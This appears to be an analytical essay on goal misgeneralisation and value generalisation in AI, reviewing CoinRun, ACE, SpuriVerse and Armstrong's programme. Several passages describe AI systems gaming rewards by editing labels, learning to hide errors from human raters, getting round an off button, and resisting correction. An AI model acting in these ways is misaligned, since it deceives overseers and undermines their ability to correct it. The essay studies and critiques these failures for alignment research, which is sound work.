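An agent that asks for help or acts cautiously may still be pursuing something its designers never meant. To find out, they have to test it in situations where the intended goal and the likely mistaken goals lead to different behaviour. The choice of situations matters because an agent can succeed by luck or fail for reasons unrelated to its goal.

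### What a fair test needs

The rival readings of the goal should lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define this precisely for games with many levels. They compare the true goal with a *proxy*, a mistaken goal that leads to similar behaviour in training. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the highest possible true score by more than a chosen amount. Moving the coin in CoinRun doesn't always create a distinguishing level. If the coin lands in a passage that every route goes through, an agent that only heads right will still collect it.

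The agent should also get no information about rewards after the change. If it did, the test would show that it can learn a new goal rather than extend the old one. In the strictest version, the agent first encounters the altered levels when the experimenters score it. A looser version lets it explore some of them beforehand without rewards, as a deployed system could.

The agent also has to stay competent, since an agent that gets stuck provides little evidence about its goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, check this by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it was heading for some destination and that it was following an arbitrary rule. In a grid world small enough for the full calculation, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that went efficiently to the wrong square and 0.07 for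 one that got lost.

Shah, Varma and colleagues add in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that developers could tune it to do the task quickly compared with training it from scratch. Without this condition, a failure might only show that the agent lacks the skill.

Finally, the score has to account for accidental hits, because an agent running to the right will touch many coins it isn't aiming for. Experimenters can make the coin invisible and count how often the agent still touches it. If the agent touches the coin no more often when the coin is visible, it probably isn't trying to reach it.

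### CoinRun with the coin moved

CoinRun first appeared in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), as a test of whether agents could handle new levels of a familiar kind. A level ends when the agent gets the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. They were the first to show that trained agents run past the coin when it is placed elsewhere. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently.

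The agents might have learned to reach the wall rather than to go right, which would explain the same behavior, so the researchers built levels in which the agent could walk through the wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through to the other side.

The training algorithm, PPO, also produces a *critic*, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin did not discernibly change its estimates. So the agent's behaviour fitted "go right", the critic's estimates fitted "reach the wall", and neither fitted the goal that had earned the agent rewards. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

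When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often on the altered levels, and more variety helped further. Agents needed more variety in a maze game. Those trained with a piece of cheese in one corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

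Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a small amount of variety may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average, so training that stops within ε of the best possible score can leave that agent in place whenever

α ≤ ε

When the coin is moved in 2% of levels, ignoring it lowers expected reward by at most 0.02. The theorem shows only that training can fail in this way, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that moving the coin in 2% of levels helped a lot in CoinRun.

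Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels with high *regret*, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is out of its way, so the adversary keeps producing such levels until the agent changes. In grid worlds, this made agents more robust than training on randomly drawn levels did, although some still pursued the proxy. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, the method requires a simulator that can produce levels where the goal and the proxy lead to different behavior, and a reward that is correct in those levels. Developers who can meet both requirements have an attractive way to prevent the failure, but by supplying the correct reward they have already extended the goal to the new levels themselves.

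Shah and colleagues independently reproduced the original CoinRun failure with a different training algorithm and network. They averaged the results over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 levels. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agents' scores, so the agents probably got the coins they did by accident. Langosco and colleagues had found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that treated it as invisible, so their agent may have been slightly attracted to it. In the replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. It is therefore well established that the failure occurs and that developers can fix it if they know what to vary.

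### Aligned AI's attempt without new rewards

Aligned AI's *CoinRun* tried to correct the goal without varying the coin's position in the rewarded levels. Its standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. On 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, it got the coin 59.13% of the time. A simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got it 55.50% of the time. The researchers suggest that the standard agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

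The new agent was trained with rewards in the same way. It then explored 50 altered levels without rewards, moving mainly to the right, and stored the images from the first 50 time steps of each. The ACE algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

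The "prudent" version maximised the average of the two candidates. In the other version, the system could show a person two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and the person would pick the right one, providing one bit of information about the goal. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on altered levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the random mover |
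|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 55.50% | |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| After one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The paper calls the last result "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". This compares the gains in the right-hand column (16.20 / 3.63 is about 4.5), not the number of coins collected. The agent's success rate was 12.57 percentage points higher than the standard agent's, or about a fifth higher in relative terms, and it still missed the coin in 28.30% of levels.

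The four-fold figure depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The random mover often dies or gets stuck, so it probably hits fewer coins by accident than a skilled agent would. Shah and colleagues' results with invisible coins suggest that accidents may account for nearly all of the standard agent's score. If so, its true gain is close to zero, and dividing by it makes no sense. The difference of 12.57 points is a better summary, but it may also include some accidents, because the ACE agent could have become better at surviving. The paper doesn't give a score with invisible coins for any of its agents. It does show the ACE agent jumping back for a coin it had already passed, which is hard to explain as an accident, but only in a single level.

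With 50,000 test levels, luck in which levels came up would rarely shift a score by more than half a point, so the differences between these agents are real. But the paper gives only one score for each kind of agent, and we can't tell from that how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

### What the CoinRun scores leave open

The ACE agent's 50,000 test levels were new to it, but unlike the standard agent, it had already explored and trained on levels with the same change. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same 100,000 extra steps and reward it for reaching the right-hand end. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the extra steps amount to only 0.05% of the original training. That small amount also suggests that the agent met Shah and colleagues' condition of being quickly tunable to the intended task.

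The test also lacks an upper bound, because Aligned AI didn't train an agent with the true reward on randomly placed coins. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents learn a nearly optimal policy for ordinary CoinRun levels, given enough levels and training time, but some randomly placed coins may be very hard to reach. ACE closed about 35% of the gap between the standard agent and the best achievable result if an agent trained with the true reward would have scored 95%, and about 79% if it would have scored 75%. The misses could reflect a poor concept of the coin, too little practice or difficult levels, and each would call for a different improvement.

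Only the prudent agent extended its goal without further information about it, and it beat the standard agent by 6.29 points. The other agent gained more, but it needed a person to recognise the right goal from two pictures. This is easy when the goal is a coin, but it might be much harder when the pictures represent competing interpretations of "support this user".

The experiment covers one game with two readings, and the experimenters knew both in advance. The exploration strategy also suits CoinRun, where moving right takes the agent past much of the level. ACE was proprietary when the paper appeared, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment from its description. Daniels and colleagues have since published a loss function for ACE classifiers, which should make replication easier, but no one seems to have independently replicated the CoinRun result.

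The paper's results support the claim that, in one game, unrewarded experience and a single human choice made an agent noticeably more likely to get the coin. This is useful because the agent's original rewards could never have separated the two goals. But it is a much narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that ACE should solve many other tests of goal misgeneralisation and "could scale to a full solution".

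### Smiling faces and written words

Aligned AI also produced HappyFaces, a benchmark for classifiers. The idea goes back to an example Armstrong describes in his AXRP interview. An AI earns reward for images of smiling people, all of which have "happy" written on them, while images of people who aren't smiling have "sad" written on them. If the AI becomes able to edit the text, it can earn reward without making anyone smile.

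In HappyFaces, the words and expressions always agree in the labelled images but sometimes conflict in the unlabelled ones. An algorithm must produce one classifier for the words and another for the expressions. The final score averages accuracy on both tasks, with all four combinations of word and expression equally common. A score of 75% is poor, because two classifiers that both rely on the words would achieve it by being right every time about the words and half the time about the expressions.

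The benchmark tests whether an algorithm can find both readings without being told what they are. A developer could easily pass it unfairly, for example by cropping each image so that one classifier sees only the face and the other only the text. This would supply the distinction that the algorithm is meant to discover. The benchmark also doesn't include an agent, so a good score doesn't show that an agent would act on the right reading.

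### Misleading features in photographs

Language models learn from far more varied data than a CoinRun agent, but they can still infer the wrong task from a few examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as "j + o − 6" after asking for the unknown values. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. When they then asked for 6 + 2, the model often replied "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted "ask something, then answer" better than "ask for what is missing". Gopher is several generations old, so the example shows how such a test can work rather than what current models would do.

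Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for misleading correlations in models that answer questions about images. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o to pick out errors that might come from a misleading feature, such as ski poles held by someone who is only walking, and people checked its selections. For each remaining question, an image generator produced ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 different correlations.

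The paired pictures serve much the same purpose as the invisible coin. They let the researchers check that a model fails because of the ski poles and not because the question is hard.

On the original photographs, all 15 models did worse than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. The best model scored 37.9%. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The comparison with guessing understates the models' ability, because the researchers had chosen photographs that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models probably make similar mistakes. On the generated pictures with misleading features, the best model scored 51.5%. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

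Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on generated pictures for most of the correlations, then tested them on correlations left out of training. The table gives the models' accuracy on the original photographs for those correlations and on ordinary questions.

| Model | Unseen correlations, before | Unseen correlations, after | Ordinary questions, before | Ordinary questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
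| Llama-3.2-11B | 41.6% | 80.0% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2% | 78.4% | 81.2% | 67.2% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. That would be very useful for concept extrapolation, since developers could train the skill on known correlations and rely on it for unknown ones. However, in all the training pictures, the answer suggested by the most striking feature was wrong, so a model could also do well by learning to distrust the obvious answer. That would explain why the models got worse at ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training reduced this decline but didn't eliminate it. With this mixture, Llama scored 71.2% on the unseen correlations and 64.7% on ordinary questions.

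Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing the fine-tuned models new pictures in which the striking feature points to the correct answer. A model that had learned to use the whole scene should do well on them, while one that had learned to reject the answer that the striking feature suggests should do badly. The lower scores on ordinary questions suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

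SpuriVerse is also only a partial test of goals. Each question specifies what the model should find out, so a wrong answer usually means that the model misread the picture. For example, a model that mistakes a walker for a skier may still understand what it is supposed to do.

### Training on one value and measuring the others

A 2026 study of small language models, *may research note*, is closer to the subject of values. It tests how training a model to follow one constraint affects how well it follows others. The researchers took nine constraints from published rules for AI systems, including rules against affirming delusions, telling white lies and using stereotypes. For each one, a program generated situations in which the constraint conflicted with another value, such as the user's autonomy. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each constraint, using pairs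 of replies in which the better reply followed it.

To measure how training on one constraint affected another, they calculated

effect = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

The old rate is how often the model followed the second constraint before it was trained on the first, and the new rate is how often it did so afterwards. For example, suppose a model refuses to affirm delusions in 60% of cases before it is trained against white lies and in 80% afterwards. The result is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so the training closed half of the gap between the old rate and 100%.

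These side effects were fairly consistent. The researchers ranked all 72 pairs of different constraints by the size of the effect and compared the rankings with a correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was about 0.8 when they repeated the experiment on different portions of the data, and about 0.63 when they trained another model of similar origin. A method that needed much less computation, which compared the directions in the model's activations that corresponded to each value, gave about 0.32.

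So developers could partly predict the effects of training on one value before they train a model, but a correlation of 0.32 is modest, and 72 pairs among nine constraints are a small sample. The study also measures whether a value spreads, but not whether it spreads correctly. A model that became more cautious about everything would score well, because choosing the constraint over the competing value is scored as correct in every situation. To test concept extrapolation, the study would also need cases where a constraint shouldn't apply, such as when a novelist asks for a convincing speech by a deluded character.

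The study tested all the constraints in conversation. It mentions a more relevant kind of failure, in which models that are careful in a chat take risky actions, such as permanently deleting emails, once they control software. It lists experiments on these changes of setting as future work.

### A chicken described as a fellow

Armstrong tried a single prompt on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in 2026. He based it on the story that Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this fellow isn't a real human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition. The model's answer supported the second listener. It mentioned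 Diogenes but not the possibility that the fellow was a chicken.

Armstrong takes this as a sign that language models reason well about the concepts in a description but don't notice when it leaves out the important one. That may be true, but one reply to one prompt is weak evidence. He didn't report repeated runs, other wordings or answers from people. Many people would surely also assume that a "fellow" in such a story is human. He admits that the prompt was misleading and says that this was the point. The people in the original story could see the chicken, while the model had only the words. A proper experiment would use many descriptions, half of them misleading, and compare the model with people who read the same text.

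### Changed data or a changed ontology?

Nearly all of these experiments change what the system encounters but not how it represents the world. When the coin moves, the CoinRun agent receives the same kind of image through the same network. The misleading photographs show familiar things in unusual combinations. These are good tests of goal misgeneralisation, but the agent in de Blanc's temperature example had a different problem, because its model changed while the room stayed the same.

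Another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes a little closer to splintering. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. This split the single training target into a colour and a shape. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. But the network had received colours and shapes as input from the beginning, so the split may have been in its surroundings rather than in its model.

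Aligned AI's experiment may have involved a real change of ontology. Trinh and colleagues found signs that an ordinary CoinRun agent doesn't represent the coin at all. If that was also true of Aligned AI's agent, it must have learned to represent coins before it could go back for one. The goal would then have moved from a model without coins to one with them. But nobody examined the network before and after the extra training, so this is a guess.

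In that study, the researchers changed one of a language model's values by fine-tuning it on a constraint, then measured its other values. The fine-tuning probably changed some of the model's internal representations too. But to test whether a goal survives a change of ontology, they would have to change how the model represents the world, without training it on values, and then measure what it pursues.

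### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have replaced a learning agent's world model, kept its goal and then measured what the agent does. De Blanc's corridor test comes closest, but he wrote both models by hand and only translated the utility function, without having an agent act on it.

CoinRun would be a convenient place to start. Researchers could train model A on ordinary levels, where it can predict rewards without distinguishing the coin from the end of the level. They would then train a reward function that takes A's internal variables as input. Next, they would train model B, which has a different architecture, on unrewarded recordings of levels with coins in many places. B would have to track coins to predict those recordings well. Finally, they would replace A with B and stop all rewards. The agent would face an ontological crisis because the old reward function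 couldn't take B's variables as input.

They could then compare methods of translation. One is de Blanc's search for a map between the models. Another follows Armstrong's advice to return to the original training data, by running B on the old recordings and fitting a new reward function to the old rewards. That function could still mean "go right", so a third method is to have ACE produce both readings. Testing each method in four conditions would separate the effects of the two changes.

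| | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, old goal | Is the agent competent? | Does it misgeneralise in the usual way? |
| Model B, translated goal | Did the goal survive the new model? | Did it become "get the coin" or "go right"? |

Existing experiments lack the lower left-hand condition. Its levels are the same as in training, so if an agent that can plan well with model B fails there, the translation caused the failure.

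The score should also have a floor and a ceiling. The floor would be the number of coins that an agent using model B hits by accident when the coin is made invisible. The ceiling would be the number hit by an agent using model B with the true reward. The researchers could then report how much of the gap each method closed, as Mallen and colleagues did for their probes.

Aligned AI's experiment had only a rough lower baseline and no upper one. Several training runs for each method would show whether a difference between methods was due to more than chance.

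Some levels should contain objects that may or may not count under the original goal, such as a silver coin or a picture of a coin. On those levels, the agent should get credit for asking about these objects and lose credit for asking about ordinary coins. Otherwise, a method could score well by always confidently picking one reading, or by stopping at everything new.

The researchers would have to decide which answers count as correct before running the test. In the maze with the gem and the line, Langosco and colleagues say that choosing the gem is a failure only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

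## What must already be known about the target

To test whether a goal survived, researchers must decide in advance which answers are correct. If every other step also needed those answers, the methods would be of little use, because designers who had the answers could write them into the goal. An *alignment target* is the goal an AI is supposed to have, as distinct from the means of giving it that goal. How much of the target must someone know before the methods can work?

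### What people supply at each step

Every method requires some input from people. The table lists the input each method uses and whether it is enough to determine what the goal means in new situations.

| Step | What people supply | Does it settle new cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what the goal refers to | Correct labels on easy questions, for Mallen and colleagues' probes | Only if the network represents truth in much the same way on hard questions |
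| Translating the goal | The old utility function and a measure of how well two models match | Yes for the end of de Blanc's corridor, no for two identical rooms |
| Detecting gaps | A list of hypotheses and a tolerance for disagreement | No, but the list has to include the right hypothesis |
| Producing rival readings | Labelled examples, new examples on which the readings differ, and an estimate of how often they differ | No |
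| Choosing a reading | A choice between candidates | Yes |
| Acting under ambiguity | A prior over rewards, with a scale and a zero point, or a mentor | A mentor settles each case the agent brings to them, while a prior only has to include the right reward |
| Testing | The correct answers in the new setting | Yes |

So people do supply the answer, but mostly by recognising it. The person who made the one-bit choice in Aligned AI's CoinRun experiment didn't have to define a coin. Recognising the right candidate is much easier than describing it, just as most people can recognise a tree but few could write a definition that covers every tree.

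Recognizing the target doesn't take many questions. If each answer halves the list of candidates, ten questions are enough for about a thousand candidates and twenty for about a million. It is harder to ensure that the right candidate is on the list, that the question shows the person how the candidates differ, and that the person has a view on those differences.

It also matters who interprets the goal. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is a matter of degree, and that people should ask whose interests an AI serves and what they give up to align it. He uses the principal-agent framework from economics, which studies cases where one party acts on behalf of another. If a chatbot's goal is "support this user", then the user, the user's family and the company that runs the chatbot might each interpret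 it differently. Concept extrapolation could extend all three interpretations, but it has no rule for deciding between them.

### Wants and mistakes

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out what people want without asking them, by inferring a reward function from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it can't work from behaviour alone when nobody knows how rational the person is.

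Suppose a woman buys a snack every afternoon. She takes an apple when she is rested and chocolate when she is tired. An explanation of her behaviour has two parts. A reward function R represents what she wants, and a planner p turns wants into actions, including any mistakes she makes. If π is her policy (what she does in each situation), the explanation fits when

p(R) = π

At least four explanations fit. The last two columns show what a helper who believed each one would give her.

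| Planner | Reward | Snack when rested | Snack when tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Apple is better when rested, chocolate when tired | Apple | Chocolate |
| Picks the best option when rested, the worst when tired | Apple is always better | Apple | Apple |
| Always picks the worst option | Chocolate is better when rested, apple when tired | Chocolate | Apple |
| Follows this habit whatever she wants | Both are equally good | Either | Either |

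All four explanations make the same predictions about every shop and every day, so watching her for longer would not show which is correct. Most people would take the first or second seriously and dismiss the third as absurd. An AI that prefers simple explanations would not necessarily dismiss it too.

But the third explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, since it only reverses the reward and the planner. The first two are also about equally simple. Both have to include the fact that her choice depends on tiredness, one in the reward and the other in the planner. A preference for short explanations depends only on total length, so it gives no reason to favor either of these two.

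The general argument measures complexity by K, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A short program can take any explanation that fits and compute the behaviour from it, by applying p to R. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a constant. Another short program can take the behaviour and turn it into the "habit" explanation, with a planner that always outputs π and a reward of zero. Together these give

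K(habit explanation) ≤ K(true explanation) + constant

The same argument applies to the planner that always picks the best option and the one that always picks the worst. The true explanation is probably longer than any of the three, because real human wants and biases contain more detail than is needed to reproduce the behaviour. Someone could invent a programming language that expresses human wants briefly, but they would be building information about those wants into the language.

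The differences matter because the explanations imply different ways to help her. If the first is true, a helper who believed the third would give her the wrong snack every time. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where it doesn't matter in practice which of two theories a physicist uses if they make identical predictions. Two theories about a person can predict the same behavior but imply opposite advice.

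Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs some simple "normative" assumptions that it can't deduce from observation. One might be that people usually want what they say they want. If the woman says she regrets the chocolate, that is evidence for the second explanation only if the AI already assumes she is sincere. Speaking is behaviour too, and a planner that always picks the worst option would make her say the opposite of what she wants.

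An earlier agenda of Armstrong's shows what a fuller set of assumptions might look like. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, it starts from *partial preferences*, simple judgements that A is better than B, each attached to the mental model the person was using at the time. The AI sorts them by level, so that a preference about preferences ("I wish I didn't want chocolate when I'm tired") ranks above an ordinary one. It then combines them into a utility function from the top level down, adjusting the procedure after each level. This would give the tired woman an apple. But putting higher levels first is a normative assumption, and someone who thinks people are too hard on themselves might reject it.

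The theorem shows that an AI can't learn the target from behaviour and simplicity alone, but it doesn't show that the missing input is large. Ruling out the third explanation takes one bit of information, and nearly everyone would supply the same bit.

### Borrowing a known goal

Economists have a similar problem when they infer preferences and beliefs from people's choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that behaviour doesn't identify preferences and beliefs without further restrictions. It also describes a case where researchers could identify beliefs because they already knew the goal. A professional tennis player serves to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some reasonable limits on the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could infer how players thought each type of serve affected their chances of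 winning.

An AI could learn how people make mistakes by studying them on tasks with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses methods that use such tasks, like a driving task in which everyone agrees that hitting obstacles is bad, to estimate how skilled or rational people are. The AI can then use the estimate when it doesn't know the reward. This seems useful for everyday preferences, as long as people make the same kinds of mistake in both settings. It is less promising for moral questions, because few moral tasks have rewards that everyone knows.

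Even if the AI knows how a person plans, several rewards can explain the same choices. If r is the true reward, β the discount factor (how much a reward one step later is worth now) and p(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, then every reward of the form

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

produces the same behaviour, whatever numbers the function h gives to the states. As long as the world stays the same, this ambiguity is harmless.

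The alternative reward can become harmful when the world changes. Suppose a traveller who doesn't care about toll booths gets a reward of 1 for taking a ferry and 0 for crossing a bridge that leads to a toll booth. Let β be 0.9, and let h be 10 at the toll booth and 0 elsewhere. The alternative reward gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for choosing the bridge, then −10 one step later at the booth, which is discounted to −9. The total for the bridge is still 0, so we can't tell this reward from the true one by watching the traveller. If the booth then closes and the bridge leads straight to the other side, an AI that had learned the alternative reward would give the bridge 9 and the ferry 1, and would wrongly send the traveller over the bridge.

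A wrong model of how people decide causes further errors. Some people prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but also prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. If they don't lock in the second choice, they will reverse it when day 30 arrives. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that behaviour like this doesn't contain enough information about the reward to identify the right policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how far people can depart from each of the standard models of behaviour before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Skalse and Abate think it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how people's preferences relate to their behaviour.

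Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't remove the ambiguity if they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies this case. Suppose an assistant's report shows no errors, and a person thinks it equally likely that there were none (worth 10 to them) or that the assistant hid them (worth −10). They give the report the average rating of 0. They would give the same rating if hiding errors were worth 10 and having none were worth −10. Even with exact information about the person's beliefs, an AI couldn't determine from these ratings which reward was right, and it might learn to hide errors.

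### Armstrong's programme

People therefore have to supply some of the target. In his 2026 programme on value generalisation, Armstrong aims for an AI that needs them to supply only a little. He distinguishes three ways an AI can extend its values to new situations.

In *naive generalisation*, the AI applies its existing categories without revising them. A classifier that has seen wolves only on snow may call any animal on a light background a wolf. In *guided generalisation*, people keep watching and correcting the AI, so they supply the ability to generalise. In *explicit generalisation*, which is the kind Armstrong wants, the AI itself extends concepts reliably, and human oversight is helpful but not essential.

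In the programme's third and last stage, after recognising relevant novelty and picking out the relevant concepts, the AI would reach a good decision, rerun the whole process to criticise that decision, and use outside feedback to improve it. The AI would need to ask fewer questions as people answered more of them.

He calls the hoped-for result a *pre-aligned* AI. It would have an empirical concept of "human" for prediction and a linked moral concept for deciding who counts morally. If the empirical concept stopped being useful for prediction, the AI would look for the mixture of new features that best filled the moral concept's role. This is much like Yudkowsky's default rule for heat, and it raises the same problem of how to tell which mixture is best.

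Several claims support the programme, and the arguments for them differ a lot in strength.

The best-argued claim is that values have no empirical ground truth. Scientists can test a model of the world against observations and drop any concept that doesn't help. As Armstrong points out, scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism (the theory that living things contain a special life force), but an AI can't discard "suffering" from the goal "avoid human suffering". An agent in a boat-racing game can discover by exploring that circling forever scores the most points, but not that the designers wanted it to finish the race. This fits with Armstrong's result about wants and mistakes. But people's answers can serve as a kind of ground truth where people agree, and all the tests of these methods rely on that.

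He also argues that splitting alignment into smaller problems and solving them separately would still require generalisation. For example, designers might make an AI indifferent to whether people press its off button. The AI would then have no reason to stop them from pressing it, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. To respect the button's purpose, the AI would have to apply that purpose to actions nobody had listed.

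Armstrong also considers an AI that relies on the uncoerced judgement of a well-informed person. To inform the person, the AI has to decide which details matter, perhaps including whether insects suffer, because a list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but useless. "Uncoerced" is also unclear, since "Do this or your child dies" is pressure, but people would want to hear it if it were true. These examples show that several promising ways of dividing the problem depend on generalisation, but not that every way does. Armstrong admits that systems with very narrow tasks partly avoid the difficulty.

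The claim that an AI with strong generalisation could start from a short list of principles has much less support. Armstrong compares such an AI to Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, who understands that he must throw the ring into the fires of Mount Doom and doesn't need to be told not to rename his house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace. But a short instruction is enough for Frodo because he already shares most of the values and background knowledge of the people who send him. The programme has to explain where an AI would get these.

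He mostly asserts that strong generalisation is unique to humans and that language models will probably not develop it. In his view, success on benchmarks doesn't count against this, since developers can usually adapt a model to any particular benchmark. That makes the claim hard to test. He acknowledges that both sides can read the same evidence as strong confirmation, and that his programme doesn't need the claim. If the claim is wrong, the work becomes more urgent, because AIs would learn to generalise strongly without having learned to apply this ability to values.

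Armstrong cites recent results he considers promising, including some on goal misgeneralisation that he believes no other approach has matched. Outsiders can't assess the newest results because they are unpublished and he has said he won't share all the details of his plan. His posts are also partly a pitch for funding for a company or research organisation. To his credit, he points out a weakness in an older result. ACE separated darkness from tanks in a recreation of the tank parable, but he thinks an ordinary classifier could probably do so too, given enough tanks and forests. He gives no probability of success, and calls it a judgement call to treat so many problems as one.

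### Four objections

Language models may already have most of what the programme is trying to build. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that training on huge amounts of human writing plausibly gives models human-like concepts of honesty and harmlessness early on. One critic of Armstrong's goes further and expects the models' values to generalise about as widely as people's do, with uncertainty in the same places. Armstrong agrees that models are good at discussing moral concepts, but replies that they may pick the wrong ones to discuss, and that an AI can know which course people would consider best without following it. The second reply is right, but it changes the task. If models already know how human values extend, developers mainly need to connect that knowledge to the models' goals and may not need a new algorithm for extending values.

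Another objection is that developers should build AIs that follow instructions, including instructions that correct earlier ones. An AI that pursued slightly wrong values might resist correction, whereas one that misunderstood an instruction could accept a new one. More capable AIs could later help people solve the harder problem of values. Armstrong's argument about the off button still applies, because an AI has to extend concepts such as "correction" and "the person in charge" to new cases. But that is fewer concepts than human values involve, and a person who notices a mistake can fix it. The objection seems strong as long as people can see and reverse the AI's mistakes.

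Critics have also asked how anyone could verify that an AI had extended values correctly. Armstrong answers that if researchers had a good theory of generalisation and an algorithm that implements it, they could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI generalises human values at least as well as any human would. He borrows a distinction from numerical computing between local error, which is made in one step, and global error, which accumulates over many. He says proper generalisation would limit the global error, which would address the case of the AI that lost "cube" from "red cube" through a series of reasonable steps. But no such theory exists yet, and it is unclear what "as well as any human" means on questions where thoughtful people disagree.

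Armstrong mostly agrees with the last objection, that the research could make AIs more dangerous. To extend "make people smile" to "make people happy", an AI has to learn how smiles relate to hormones, brain activity and what people say about their feelings, and which of these it could manipulate. An algorithm that did this for a value could do it for any other goal. He therefore expects the work to increase AI capabilities, although one commenter expects little effect. He proposes doing the research early, while models are weaker and easier to control.

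Armstrong also argues that a company could keep dangerous findings private more easily than an academic group could. An independent ethics board would own the company's intellectual property and could block its use. He concedes that the board's power would be only theoretical if the staff could continue the work at a partner organisation. Secrecy would make his claims harder to check, which is a serious drawback for a method whose main difficulty is verification.

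### Could values have a structure?

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives a more hopeful reason to think a small amount of input could be enough. He argues that human values have a structure that an AI could use to predict values it has never seen.

Structure in a person's values could reduce how much an AI has to learn about them. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether an outcome involves pain or a broken promise, can combine in 1,024 ways. If the person's values had no structure, the AI would have to learn a separate number for each combination. If each feature simply added or subtracted a fixed amount, it would need only eleven numbers, one for each feature and one for the starting point. Eleven well-chosen judgements would then be enough to predict the other 1,013. Human values surely don't add up so neatly, but weaker regularities would help too. Researchers can test the idea by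 hiding some of people's judgements and trying to predict them.

None of the earlier judgements determines the weight of an eleventh feature, so the AI could estimate it only if the structure also explained why people value what they do. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* looks for such an explanation in biology, treating moral intuitions as facts about a social species that scientists can study without settling what is right. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that values have no empirical ground truth, at least if the target is what people's intuitions would be. Someone still has to decide that those intuitions are the target, because even a theory that perfectly predicted the woman's choice of snack would fit all four explanations of it.

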